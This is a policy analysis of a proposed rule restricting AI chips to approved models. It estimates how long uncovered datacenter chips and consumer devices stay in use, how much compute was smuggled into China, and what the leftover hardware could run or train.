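Zeoli reports that Delta's operators physically replaced only four A100s and two H100s, or 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year. The H100 rate is uncertain because it is based on two replacements in less than five months. Delta's chips were also fairly lightly used. Cui and colleagues found that the A100s were busy about half the time and the H100s only about a fifth. Oak Ridge National Laboratory provides a better test of heavy use, having run 27,756 older V100s at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Zeoli reports that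 only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory error that the chip cannot correct.

GPUs fared much worse on Titan, an older Oak Ridge machine. Titan ran 18,688 GPUs for nearly seven years and needed three rounds of repair work on them, according to *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020). *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of computing hardware is lost each year, citing Titan's GPUs, which lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing.

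That rate looks far too high, even for Titan. At 30% a year, only about 12% of GPUs would have survived seven years without a failure. *SSH-Net* (2026) counted 4,220 first failures among 19,319 Titan GPUs, which leaves 78% without one. The 2.8-year average may therefore cover only the GPUs that failed. If all 19,319 had served for seven years, the failure rate would be about 3.5% a year. The true rate was higher, perhaps twice as high, because many of the GPUs were replacements installed partway through.

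Failures alone would remove old chips slowly. It would take 69 years for half of them to fail at a failure rate of 1% a year, and more than 13 years at 5%. Chips may fail more often as they age, but most leave service because their owners decide to replace them.

Cloud companies have often kept old chips for many years before retiring them. Zeoli reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and that Microsoft's Azure had retired the V100 after eight. According to Goedecke, Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation. Fintool reported that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server except after a failure, because customers still wanted them. Research centres can plan for even longer. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language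 Model* (2026) spreads the manufacturing emissions of the processors in France's Jean Zay supercomputer over ten years, assuming the operator will reuse the GPUs and memory.

Owners keep old chips because they can rent them out for more than they cost to run. Zeoli puts the rent for an A100 at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour in 2026, down about 18% a year since 2020. Running one costs about $0.40 an hour in electricity and datacenter space. If the rent kept falling at that rate, it would take another five to seven years to reach the running cost, and the first A100s would then be 11 to 13 years old.

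An owner short of electricity or space might replace old chips earlier, since newer ones do more work with the same power. But Rajgopal notes that new chips may need different buildings, power supplies and cooling, so an owner can't always swap them in. Strong demand also keeps old chips in use longer. Rental prices for older Nvidia chips rose in 2026, and the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029.

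### What happens when owners sell old chips

A chip may stay in use for years after it leaves a large datacenter. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a 128-GPU computer entirely from second-hand parts and ran it for a year. They used V100s, which are two generations older than the H100. A V100 with 16 GB of memory cost $10,000 at launch, about $200 when they bought theirs in 2024 and $60 in March 2026. By then the price of a 40 GB A100 had fallen from $12,000 to $1,900.

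The whole computer cost about $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost $22,000 in March 2026. Cao and colleagues tested the used GPUs before installing them and rejected those that performed badly. During the year, one GPU, five CPUs and two network cards failed. Another 50 faults needed only a reset or restart. That record suggests careful buyers can get a dependable machine, although one cluster can't show how often used chips fail in general.

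The old chips were much less efficient than new ones. Running Llama 70B, the cluster generated about 1,500 tokens per second across all users, compared with 37,000 for a $600,000 server with eight B200s. The cluster's electricity cost per token was about 40 times the server's. A commercial service would need very cheap electricity to compete on models of that size, but someone who mainly wanted to run a model that new chips would block might accept the cost. With 2,048 GB of memory, the cluster could also hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits.

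The end of official software support doesn't necessarily stop this kind of reuse. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from CUDA in August 2025, but owners can keep using older versions, and Cao and colleagues wrote their own software for serving models. Epoch AI's stock estimates exclude Nvidia chips sold before 2022, so most V100s would be on top of the 50 million H100e.

Resale would also make the remaining gap harder to police, because chips would pass from a few large companies to many brokers and small buyers. A government could require large owners to register every sale or to destroy chips they no longer want. Destroying chips would shorten their working lives, but owners would lose the resale value, and small companies and universities would lose a cheap source of computing power.

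### How long consumer devices last

The evidence for consumer devices is more limited. The date someone buys a replacement is a poor guide to when the old device stops working, because people give old phones to relatives, sell graphics cards online and keep spare laptops.

An average life of about five years for gaming cards fits the sales and survey figures. If lives were spread evenly from zero to ten years and sales had been steady, about 11% of the cards in use in September 2026 would have been sold in 2019 or earlier. In Valve's survey, 22% of cards were models launched by the end of 2019. If all of those cards had also been sold by then, the average life would be a little over six years.

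Six years is a reasonable assumption for PCs, including Macs, but little direct evidence supports it. *Obsolescence* (Babbage, 2025) describes a five-year-old MacBook Pro that had just received its last major system update. A computer that no longer gets updates is less secure, but it can still run a model offline. For phones, four years matches the average time between replacements, though a phone will stay in use longer if its owner passes it on.

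The rise in memory prices may lengthen all these lives, because people who postpone buying a new device usually keep using the old one.

### How long each class would take to disappear

The table shows how long the number of old devices would take to fall to half, a tenth and a hundredth of the number in use when the rule starts. It assumes that all new devices in the class comply with the allowlist from that day, that nobody retrofits old ones, and that working lives are spread evenly over the range shown. It also assumes 2.5-fold growth in sales before the rule starts for datacenter chips, and flat sales for the other devices.

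| Class | Assumed working life (years) | Years until half remain | Years until 10% remain | Years until 1% remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datacenter chips, including resale | 4 to 12 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Datacenter chips, if first owners scrap them | 3 to 7 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Gaming cards | 0 to 10 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| PCs and Macs | 0 to 12 | 3.5 | 8 | 11 |
| Phones | 0 to 8 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 7 |

The times until half remain are more reliable than the times until 1% remain, which depend on how long the most durable devices last. Even 1% of today's 200 million desktop graphics cards is 2 million cards. The best cards may also last longer than average, since they are newer and worth more to a second owner. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 only in January 2025, so under the same assumptions it would take about 4.5 years for half of the existing ones to be gone.

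These replacement times apply only where every new device complies with the rule. If regulators exempted gaming cards, new cards would replace the old ones and the gap would never close. The gap for Huawei's chips would also stay open unless China adopted the rule.

For datacenter chips, the start date matters more than any other input. If the rule started today, the uncovered stock would never exceed about 50 million H100e. If it started in two years, after 2.5-fold annual growth, the stock would be 310 million. It would then take nearly ten years to fall back to 50 million with resale, or between five and six years if first owners scrapped all their chips. With resale and twofold annual growth, the stock would return to today's level about 11 years from now, only a year sooner than with 2.5-fold growth.

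Waiting matters less for consumer devices because the number in use grows slowly, if at all. With a two-year delay, the old devices would disappear roughly two years later. The estimate for gaming cards, PCs and phones depends most on how long people keep the old ones working.

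## Does smuggling keep the gap open?

Smuggling would keep part of the gap open longer, because it takes old, unrestricted chips to places where no regulator can update or recall them. It can't create more of these chips once manufacturers stop making them. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably moved computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China, roughly 3% of the world's datacenter total. In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location checks or inventories for exported AI chips. Neither would show which models a chip runs.

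### How much computing power smugglers have moved

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power smugglers moved into China through the end of 2025. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign datacenters.

The central estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about as much as Elon Musk's xAI had at the time, and about a third of all the AI computing power in China. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would supply more than half of China's total. Smuggling doesn't add to the 20 million H100e that the world had at the end of 2025, because Nvidia sold these chips and Epoch AI's sales figures already include them.

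Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI therefore made two estimates, one from cases of diversion outside China and one from the resale market inside it.

### Evidence from diversion cases

Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege that roughly 157,000 chips, with a combined computing power of about 282,000 H100e, were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power.

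The larger case, at about 141,000 H100e, concerns Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of its servers went to a company that passed most of them on to China, but they specify only $510 million worth that arrived, in April and May 2025. The other case, at about 111,000 H100e, concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia later found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are, so Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none, some or all of them reached China.

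The allegations could overstate smuggling, since courts have not tested most of them, but they also miss whatever nobody noticed. Epoch AI corrects for both problems, roughly as follows:

smuggled total ≈ alleged total × share that is true and reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

It assumes that reports are about 80% accurate and makes further allowances for the two big cases. With the middle value for each allowance, about 153,000 of the 282,000 H100e remain. The table shows what that implies at different detection rates.

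| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's simulation gives a central estimate of 530,000 H100e from the diversion cases, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone could produce nearly all of that range. Epoch AI based its central value of about 25% partly on studies of tax evasion, where the authorities detect about a quarter of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. But it has little direct evidence for the figure, and gives the rate's upper limit as 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.

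### Evidence from the resale market

The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters could approach the sellers fairly easily because selling these chips is legal inside China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. Many sellers sold only dozens of chips a month, though one described a single order for 2,000.

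Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 H100e of chips were smuggled, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It assumes that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, that most sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find. It allows for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the US had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 and, according to the Financial Times, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips.

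Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion cases because several include specific quantities. The two estimates roughly agree, which is some reassurance that the total is in the hundreds of thousands. Their agreement isn't strong evidence for 660,000 in particular, because each interval spans about a factor of ten.

### How other estimates compare

The two other main public estimates are somewhat lower. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling for 2024, and ChinaTalk used that figure as the starting point for its 2025 estimate. The table gives central estimates, with 90% intervals for computing power.

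| Period | Measure | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Chips | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| 2025 | Chips | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2024 | H100e | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | H100e | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | H100e | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models. It estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which the Financial Times described as the most sought after. Epoch AI's combined count for the two years is 466,000 chips. Tavenner compares a similar number to the chips in one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026 in *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

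ChinaTalk built its estimate on CNAS's number, and Epoch AI's model of the resale market follows CNAS's method. An error in CNAS's assumptions about sellers could therefore affect all three estimates.

Customs records are a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026), Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted entirely of AI servers, it would equal roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100e, depending on the mix of old and new chips. Shipments through Malaysia alone would then account for about a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate.

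Trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons. For example, an importing country may record where goods were made, while the exporting country records only their next stop. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia but doesn't prove it. It also can't simply be added to the other estimates, since the missing servers may include some from the Megaspeed or Super Micro cases.

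Counts from direct records are much lower. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips explicitly mentioned in six months of government records. It says its totals almost certainly understate the true volume.

Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had spent years saying there was no evidence of it (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together supply almost half of China's AI computing power.

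### Cases in 2026

The largest case became public in March 2026, when a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people who worked for Super Micro. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the company suspended them. *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026) mentioned in October that a Super Micro contractor had been convicted, but this claim needs checking against court records.

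On October 1, US authorities arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) describes an indictment over more than $300 million of servers allegedly sent to China. At the prices in Epoch AI's case list, that would be about 12,000 to 17,000 H100e. Later that month, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported a much smaller case, in which the servers were bound for another Asian country. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025.

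| Date made public | Case | Value of servers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Super Micro, Manhattan | $2.5 billion | Three people charged, with one report of a conviction |
| October 1, 2026 | Company owner, California | More than $300 million | Arrested and charged |
| October 2026 | Shipment through Malaysia | $12.2 million | Intercepted |

Epoch AI lists an earlier prosecution of a company called Hao Global that led to a plea deal. According to the deal, 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China.

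These cases reveal little about how much smuggling took place in 2026. The Super Micro shipments that prosecutors describe in most detail reached China almost a year before the charges became public, so charges over smuggling in 2026 may not become public until 2027 or later. Epoch AI thinks the breakup of several large operations may have reduced smuggling, but it has no estimate for the year.

Prosecution can deter other smugglers, but it doesn't usually bring the chips back. Only the Malaysian interception clearly kept servers from reaching their buyer.

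### What happens to a chip once someone smuggles it

The effect on an allowlist depends on what the chip does when nobody is checking on it.

| Restriction on the chip | What the chip does after smuggling |
|---|---|
| None | Runs any model |
| Reporting software that the owner can remove | Runs any model |
| Network check, but the chip keeps working if it gets no reply | Runs any model, though a regulator may notice that it is missing |
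| Network check, and the chip stops if it gets no reply | Stops when disconnected |
| Licence that expires | Runs until the licence ends, then stops |
| Approved list that the chip enforces offline | Runs only approved models |

All the smuggled chips counted so far are in the top row, since no chip on sale enforces an allowlist. Smuggling doesn't change what these chips can run, but it puts them beyond the reach of the purchase conditions and buy-backs that could bring in a legitimate owner's chips.

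Smuggled chips may also stay in use longer than others. Epoch AI reports that they can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. Their owners also can't easily buy legal replacements, so they have more reason to keep repairing an old server than to scrap it.

Some smuggled chips may be resold to Russia. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong, at least one of them with chips from Malaysia. The deliveries are unconfirmed, but if the sales offers are genuine, even an agreement with China to recall smuggled chips would miss some of the chips.

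A chip that enforces its allowlist offline would stay restricted in any country, so a smuggled one would be a fast computer that ran only approved models. Many buyers might still want one, because the approved models could include very capable ones. Smuggling could therefore continue to undermine export controls without widening the coverage gap.

Updating the list on a smuggled chip would be harder. If regulators removed a model from the list, a chip that never connected to the internet would keep running it. Regulators could prevent this by making the chip stop working when its list expired. But every chip would then need regular contact with whoever issued the lists, and honest owners would risk losing the use of their machines if that contact failed.

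Smuggled chips are also the most exposed to physical attack. Their owners face no inspections, so they can take as long as they like and destroy some chips while learning to unlock them. They need to unlock only a few to run a large open-weight model. An offline lock therefore needs to be considerably stronger for chips that might be smuggled than for chips in inspected datacenters.

### When smuggling adds to the gap

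Before an allowlist starts, smuggling only moves unrestricted chips from one owner to another. If smugglers moved as many chips in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025, they would have brought about 1.1 million H100e into China by the end of 2026, or 2% of the world's stock of about 50 million. Two more years at the same rate would bring the total to 2.1 million H100e. If smuggling instead grew in step with chip sales and stayed at 3% of the stock, the total would be about 9 million by then, assuming 2.5-fold annual growth.

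Either amount is small compared with the whole gap, but could be a large part of what remained after a successful retrofit. If governments updated 95% of the chips in use, for example, smuggled chips at 3% of the stock would make up more than half of those not updated.

Once every new chip enforces the list, smugglers can bring more uncovered hardware into a given country, but they can't increase the world's supply, which can only shrink as chips wear out. This doesn't hold if anyone is still making unrestricted chips, which could happen in several ways.

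Smuggling would matter most if the US locked only exported chips. It might leave chips for American datacenters unrestricted because domestic buyers would object most strongly to a lock. Since most of the world's AI computing power ends up in the United States, smugglers would have a large and growing supply of unrestricted chips, and locking exports would make each of those chips worth more abroad. To prevent this, the lock would have to apply to all new chips, wherever the manufacturer planned to sell them.

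Exempt products would create a similar opening, though gaming cards are so easy to buy legally in most countries that few people would need to smuggle them. Smuggled parts can also add to the supply of unrestricted chips, even if every new Nvidia chip has a lock. Huawei uses some smuggled high-bandwidth memory in its Ascend chips, and an American allowlist wouldn't cover those chips.

### The Chip Security Act

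The Chip Security Act would make it easier to find diverted chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and by December 2026 it was one of three chip bills on their way into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). House and Senate leaders then agreed to add the three chip bills. On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. He had not signalled support for the bills before (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). As of December 4, Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban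 Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

The bills would restrict different things.

| Bill | What it would restrict | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Advanced AI chips shipped abroad | The Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory checks |
| AI Overwatch Act | Chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class | No sales to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months |
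| MATCH Act | Chipmaking machines, such as those from ASML and Tokyo Electron | Tighter limits on sales and servicing in China |

Of the bills described here, only the AI Overwatch Act is tied to a particular chip generation. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign datacenters. The MATCH Act would affect the gap less directly, by limiting how many chips China can make itself. It would give allied countries 150 days to align their own rules.

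The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 shows what the tracking might involve. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a forum post by a reader without legal training, quotes the bill's main clauses. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether someone had diverted a chip. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software, or an inspection or inventory at the customer's site. Commerce would choose among about four options, any one of which would be enough.

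The strictest option is a location check by ping, which times the chip's replies to calculate the farthest away it could be. A fast enough reply could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had not gone to China. If a chip never replies, the regulator learns that something is wrong but not where the chip has gone.

The March text applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so it apparently wouldn't cover a server that was already abroad and stayed with the same owner. At 2026 sales rates, chips totaling about 8 million H100e would go to countries other than the US in the year before the deadline, though not all of those chips would be American or advanced enough to count.

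The main benefit for an allowlist would be a more reliable record of where exported chips are. A regulator planning to retrofit or recall them would start with a better list and learn sooner when one disappeared. But a chip that passed every location check could still run any model.

Location checks would also miss remote use, because the chips are where they should be. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Scott told the December hearing of reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. An allowlist in the chip would restrict the remote customer as much as the owner.

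### Objections to chip tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, responded in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

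Foster's account is secondhand, but it fits Nvidia's later decision to make foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence. That decision makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for Nvidia's newest chips. It doesn't show how well tracking would work on older chips or against an owner trying to defeat it.

The March text also partly addresses the association's objection, because it requires only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. But that wording could allow Commerce to settle for paperwork and occasional visits.

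Rehman, by contrast, objects that the bill is too weak. It calls for "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Rehman wants random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections, and argues that the one-year deadline is too long. Commerce could act before the deadline without any change to the bill.

Nvidia has also objected on security grounds, arguing publicly in August 2025 that building back doors or kill switches into chips would give hackers a way to attack them. A location check needs neither, because it only has to read a signed reply from the chip. The objection applies more strongly to the designs that would best withstand smuggling, in which a chip stops working when its licence expires or when it can't reach a server. Such a chip has a kill switch by design, and anyone who stole the signing keys or shut down the server could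 use it to disable honest owners' chips.

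## How much could be done with the hardware left outside?

If an allowlist covered 99% of the datacenter computing power that existed at the end of 2025, the other 1% could run between 80,000 and 4.6 million AI agents at once, depending on the chips and the model. A single server could run from about ten to nearly 400 agents, and a top gaming card could run a few with a much weaker model. How much of this remaining capacity a government could accept depends on what it wants the allowlist to prevent.

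### How large a gap each aim tolerates

A government might want to stop every run of an unapproved model, large-scale use (such as a public service or thousands of agents), or large training runs.

If the aim is to stop every run, missing a single machine is a failure, because one gaming card can run a small model and one server can run a very large one. A rule that exempts gaming cards can't achieve this aim for any model that fits on them.

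Large-scale use takes more hardware, so it depends on how many uncovered chips one operator can get. At the speeds described below, 1,000 agents running a leading open-weight model would need about 700 Nvidia H200s, or 18 of the newer GB300s. The chips don't all have to be in one place, because each server or rack can run its own copy of the model.

For training, the answer depends on where regulators draw the line. The EU's AI Act, as Gomes notes, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose an H100 sustains about 400 trillion operations per second in training, roughly 40% of its 16-bit peak. The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) is then:

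10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2,900

A run a hundred times larger would need 290,000 training chips. The chips also need fast connections to one another, which usually means putting them in one datacenter.

| What the allowlist should stop | Uncovered hardware one operator would need | Share of 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Any run of an unapproved model | One gaming card or one server | Practically zero |
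| 1,000 agents on a leading open-weight model | 700 H200s or 18 GB300s | 0.004% or 0.0002% |
| Training with 10²⁵ operations in 100 days | 2,900 H100s | 0.015% |
| Training with 10²⁷ operations in 100 days | 290,000 H100s | 1.5% |

The whole gap could be much larger than these shares without defeating the last three aims, as long as nobody gained control of enough of the chips.

A 1% remainder would be 200,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later, so a company with all of the remainder would have been among the leading AI developers only a few years ago. It would also have trouble hiding, because 200,000 H100e would need about 0.3 GW of datacenter capacity, based on the 0.6 GW that came with OpenAI's 400,000. Ansari considers power monitoring already good enough to detect large clusters, although it can't distinguish AI training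 from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. An eight-chip server, however, draws only about 10 kW, similar to a home charger for an electric car.

### How many agents a 1% remainder could run

An agent here means one working session, in which a model carries out a long task with tools. Many agents can share one copy of the weights in memory. The calculation is simple:

agents at once = number of chips × agents per chip

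The second number comes from benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real coding sessions of up to 200 turns, averaging about 27,000 input tokens per request. The test adds agents until the system can no longer meet a speed target. Nvidia reports results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at a target of 30 tokens per second per agent. An H200 supported 1.4 agents, while a GB300, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia sells in racks of 72, supported 57.5.

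A different benchmark gives a much lower figure for the same chip. In MLPerf Endpoints, an industry test of coding and office tasks, Nvidia (2026) ran Kimi K3 on 48 GB300s, which handled 48 requests at once, averaging 56 tokens per second per request.

An H200 counts as one H100e and a GB300 as about 2.5, so 200,000 H100e is either 200,000 H200s or 80,000 GB300s.

| Chips in the remainder | Model | Agents per chip | Agents at once |
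|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H200s | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.4 | 280,000 |
| 80,000 GB300s | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.5 | 4.6 million |
| 80,000 GB300s | Kimi K3 | 1 | 80,000 |

The two GB300 results differ by a factor of nearly 60, only partly because of the model. Kimi K3 is 75% larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the MLPerf test also required at least 50 tokens per second instead of 30, and its sessions grew from a median of about 30,000 tokens to about 200,000. On the same test, 32 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips handled 1,024 requests at once, or 32 per chip.

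H100e can be a badly misleading measure of inference performance. The GB300 has about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of the H200 but served 41 times as many agents. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by arithmetic speed, and the GB300 has much better memory and links. Tuning may also explain part of the difference. Nvidia prepared the GB300 setup, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 setup itself and warns that it may have more room for improvement.

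If the rule starts soon, the hardware left outside it several years later would be old chips, so 280,000 is probably the most useful of the three figures. Original H100s would do worse because they have 80 GB of memory each instead of 141 GB. But even hardware that ran far fewer than 280,000 agents could support many operations with thousands of agents each. With a remainder the size of today's stock, about 50 million H100e, every figure in the last column would be 2.5 times as large.

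### One server and one gaming card

How many agents a single server can handle at once depends heavily on how much memory is left after loading the weights. In tests reported in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a server with eight Blackwell B300 chips handled 384 agents at once, and one with eight Blackwell B200s handled 196. The tests used AgentX, a coding benchmark with contexts of up to a million tokens (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026).

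The B300 has only 50% more memory than the B200, but the weights take up the same space on both. At 4 bits they need about 800 GB, which leaves roughly 1,500 GB on the B300 server and 700 GB on the B200 server. SemiAnalysis found that this spare memory held about 43 million tokens of context on the B300 server and 22 million on the B200 server, or about 112,000 tokens per agent on both. These were test loads with no guaranteed speed, so they aren't directly comparable with the AA-AgentPerf figures. At 1.4 agents per chip, a server with eight H200s would support about 11 agents.

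On an RTX 5090, the model has to be much smaller. Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, and other software needs about 2 GB, which leaves 15 GB for context. Each token of context takes about 0.1 MB, so an agent with 27,000 tokens needs 2.7 GB, and five such agents would fit. Under Epoch AI's more cautious assumption about the cache, a dense 32-billion-parameter model would leave room for only two agents with 8,000 tokens each.

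Cheaper cards are much slower. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured how long cards took to begin answering a question about 8,000 tokens of documents. The RTX 5090 took 0.45 seconds and the RTX 5060 Ti took nearly 10. Doubling the context length roughly halved the number of tokens per second.

Running 1,000 agents on these small models would take 200 to 500 RTX 5090s, costing $500,000 to $1.25 million. The cards wouldn't have to work together, since each could run its own copy of the model. All 1.1 million RTX 5090s could run 2 million to 5 million such agents, about as many as the highest estimate for the remaining datacenter chips, but the models would be much less capable and the cards are spread among a great many owners.

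### Why scattered machines are hard to combine

Owners of small machines need to pool them only if they want to run a model too large for any one of them, or to train a new model. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* found that two cards in one PC were only 1.14 to 1.57 times as fast as one, and that the main benefit of the second card was room for longer contexts. Machines pooled over the internet have a far slower connection than two cards in a PC.

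The usual way to run a large model on separate machines is to give each machine a few of the model's layers. Every token has to pass through all the machines in order before the model can start on the next. Kimi K3 at 4 bits would need 44 RTX 5090s. If each card were in a different home and each step between homes took 20 milliseconds, one token would take 0.88 seconds and a 20,000-token answer would take almost five hours. The machines could work on many people's requests at once, so their total output might be respectable, but each agent would be very slow.

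All 44 machines also have to be working at once. If each is available 99% of the time and their failures are independent, the chain is complete only 64% of the time (0.99⁴⁴). At 95% availability, that falls to about 10%. Spare machines would help, but the group would then need more owners.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method that avoids much of the delay by producing a whole passage on each trip through the chain. Across three computers on the public internet, this was faster than producing one token per trip. But developers have to train a model specially for the method, so it wouldn't speed up Kimi K3. Toth and Oprisa tested output quality only on a simple task, predicting Wikipedia text one byte at a time.

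Training over the internet has advanced further. In ordinary training, machines exchange weight adjustments after every step, which can total tens of gigabytes each time. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, calculate that one exchange would take tens of minutes on a home connection, while a whole training step in a datacenter takes less than a second. Their system, Agora, splits the model into seven stages and compresses the data passing between them about a hundredfold. Machines that hold the same stage average only a random 5% of their weights, once every 20 steps, and keep computing meanwhile.

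With this system they trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days, using 330 outside machines that came and went. Per unit of computing power, the machines processed 63% as much text as an H100 cluster would have. The run took 3.08 × 10²² operations, or 1/325 of the EU threshold, which the same machines would need about 35 years to reach. But that is three times the 10²² operations above which MIRI's draft treaty would restrict training methods, so scattered machines can already exceed a very strict limit.

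The machines were more powerful than typical gaming PCs. Each needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory, which fewer than 3% of desktop cards have, along with 80 GB of main memory and a fast connection. Half had more than 500 GB of main memory, as a server might. Nearly half of the cards were workstation or datacenter models. Pluralis, the company behind Agora, supplied about 44 machines itself, alongside roughly 60 outside ones at any time. Outside machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, which implies an average stay of about three days.

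*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run on much more expensive hardware, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Participants computed separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200s, and a server with eight costs about $600,000. An average of 17 participants contributed at once. The finished model scored about the same on standard tests as Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. Eight B200s equal about 20 H100e, so MIRI's treaty would have required each participant to move its server into a monitored facility.

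These results are separate from large companies' work on training one model across several datacenters, a distinction *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also makes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of splitting a 10 GW run across ten 1 GW sites. A company that trains this way has fast private links and owns or controls all the chips, but it is also the easiest kind of owner for a regulator to find.

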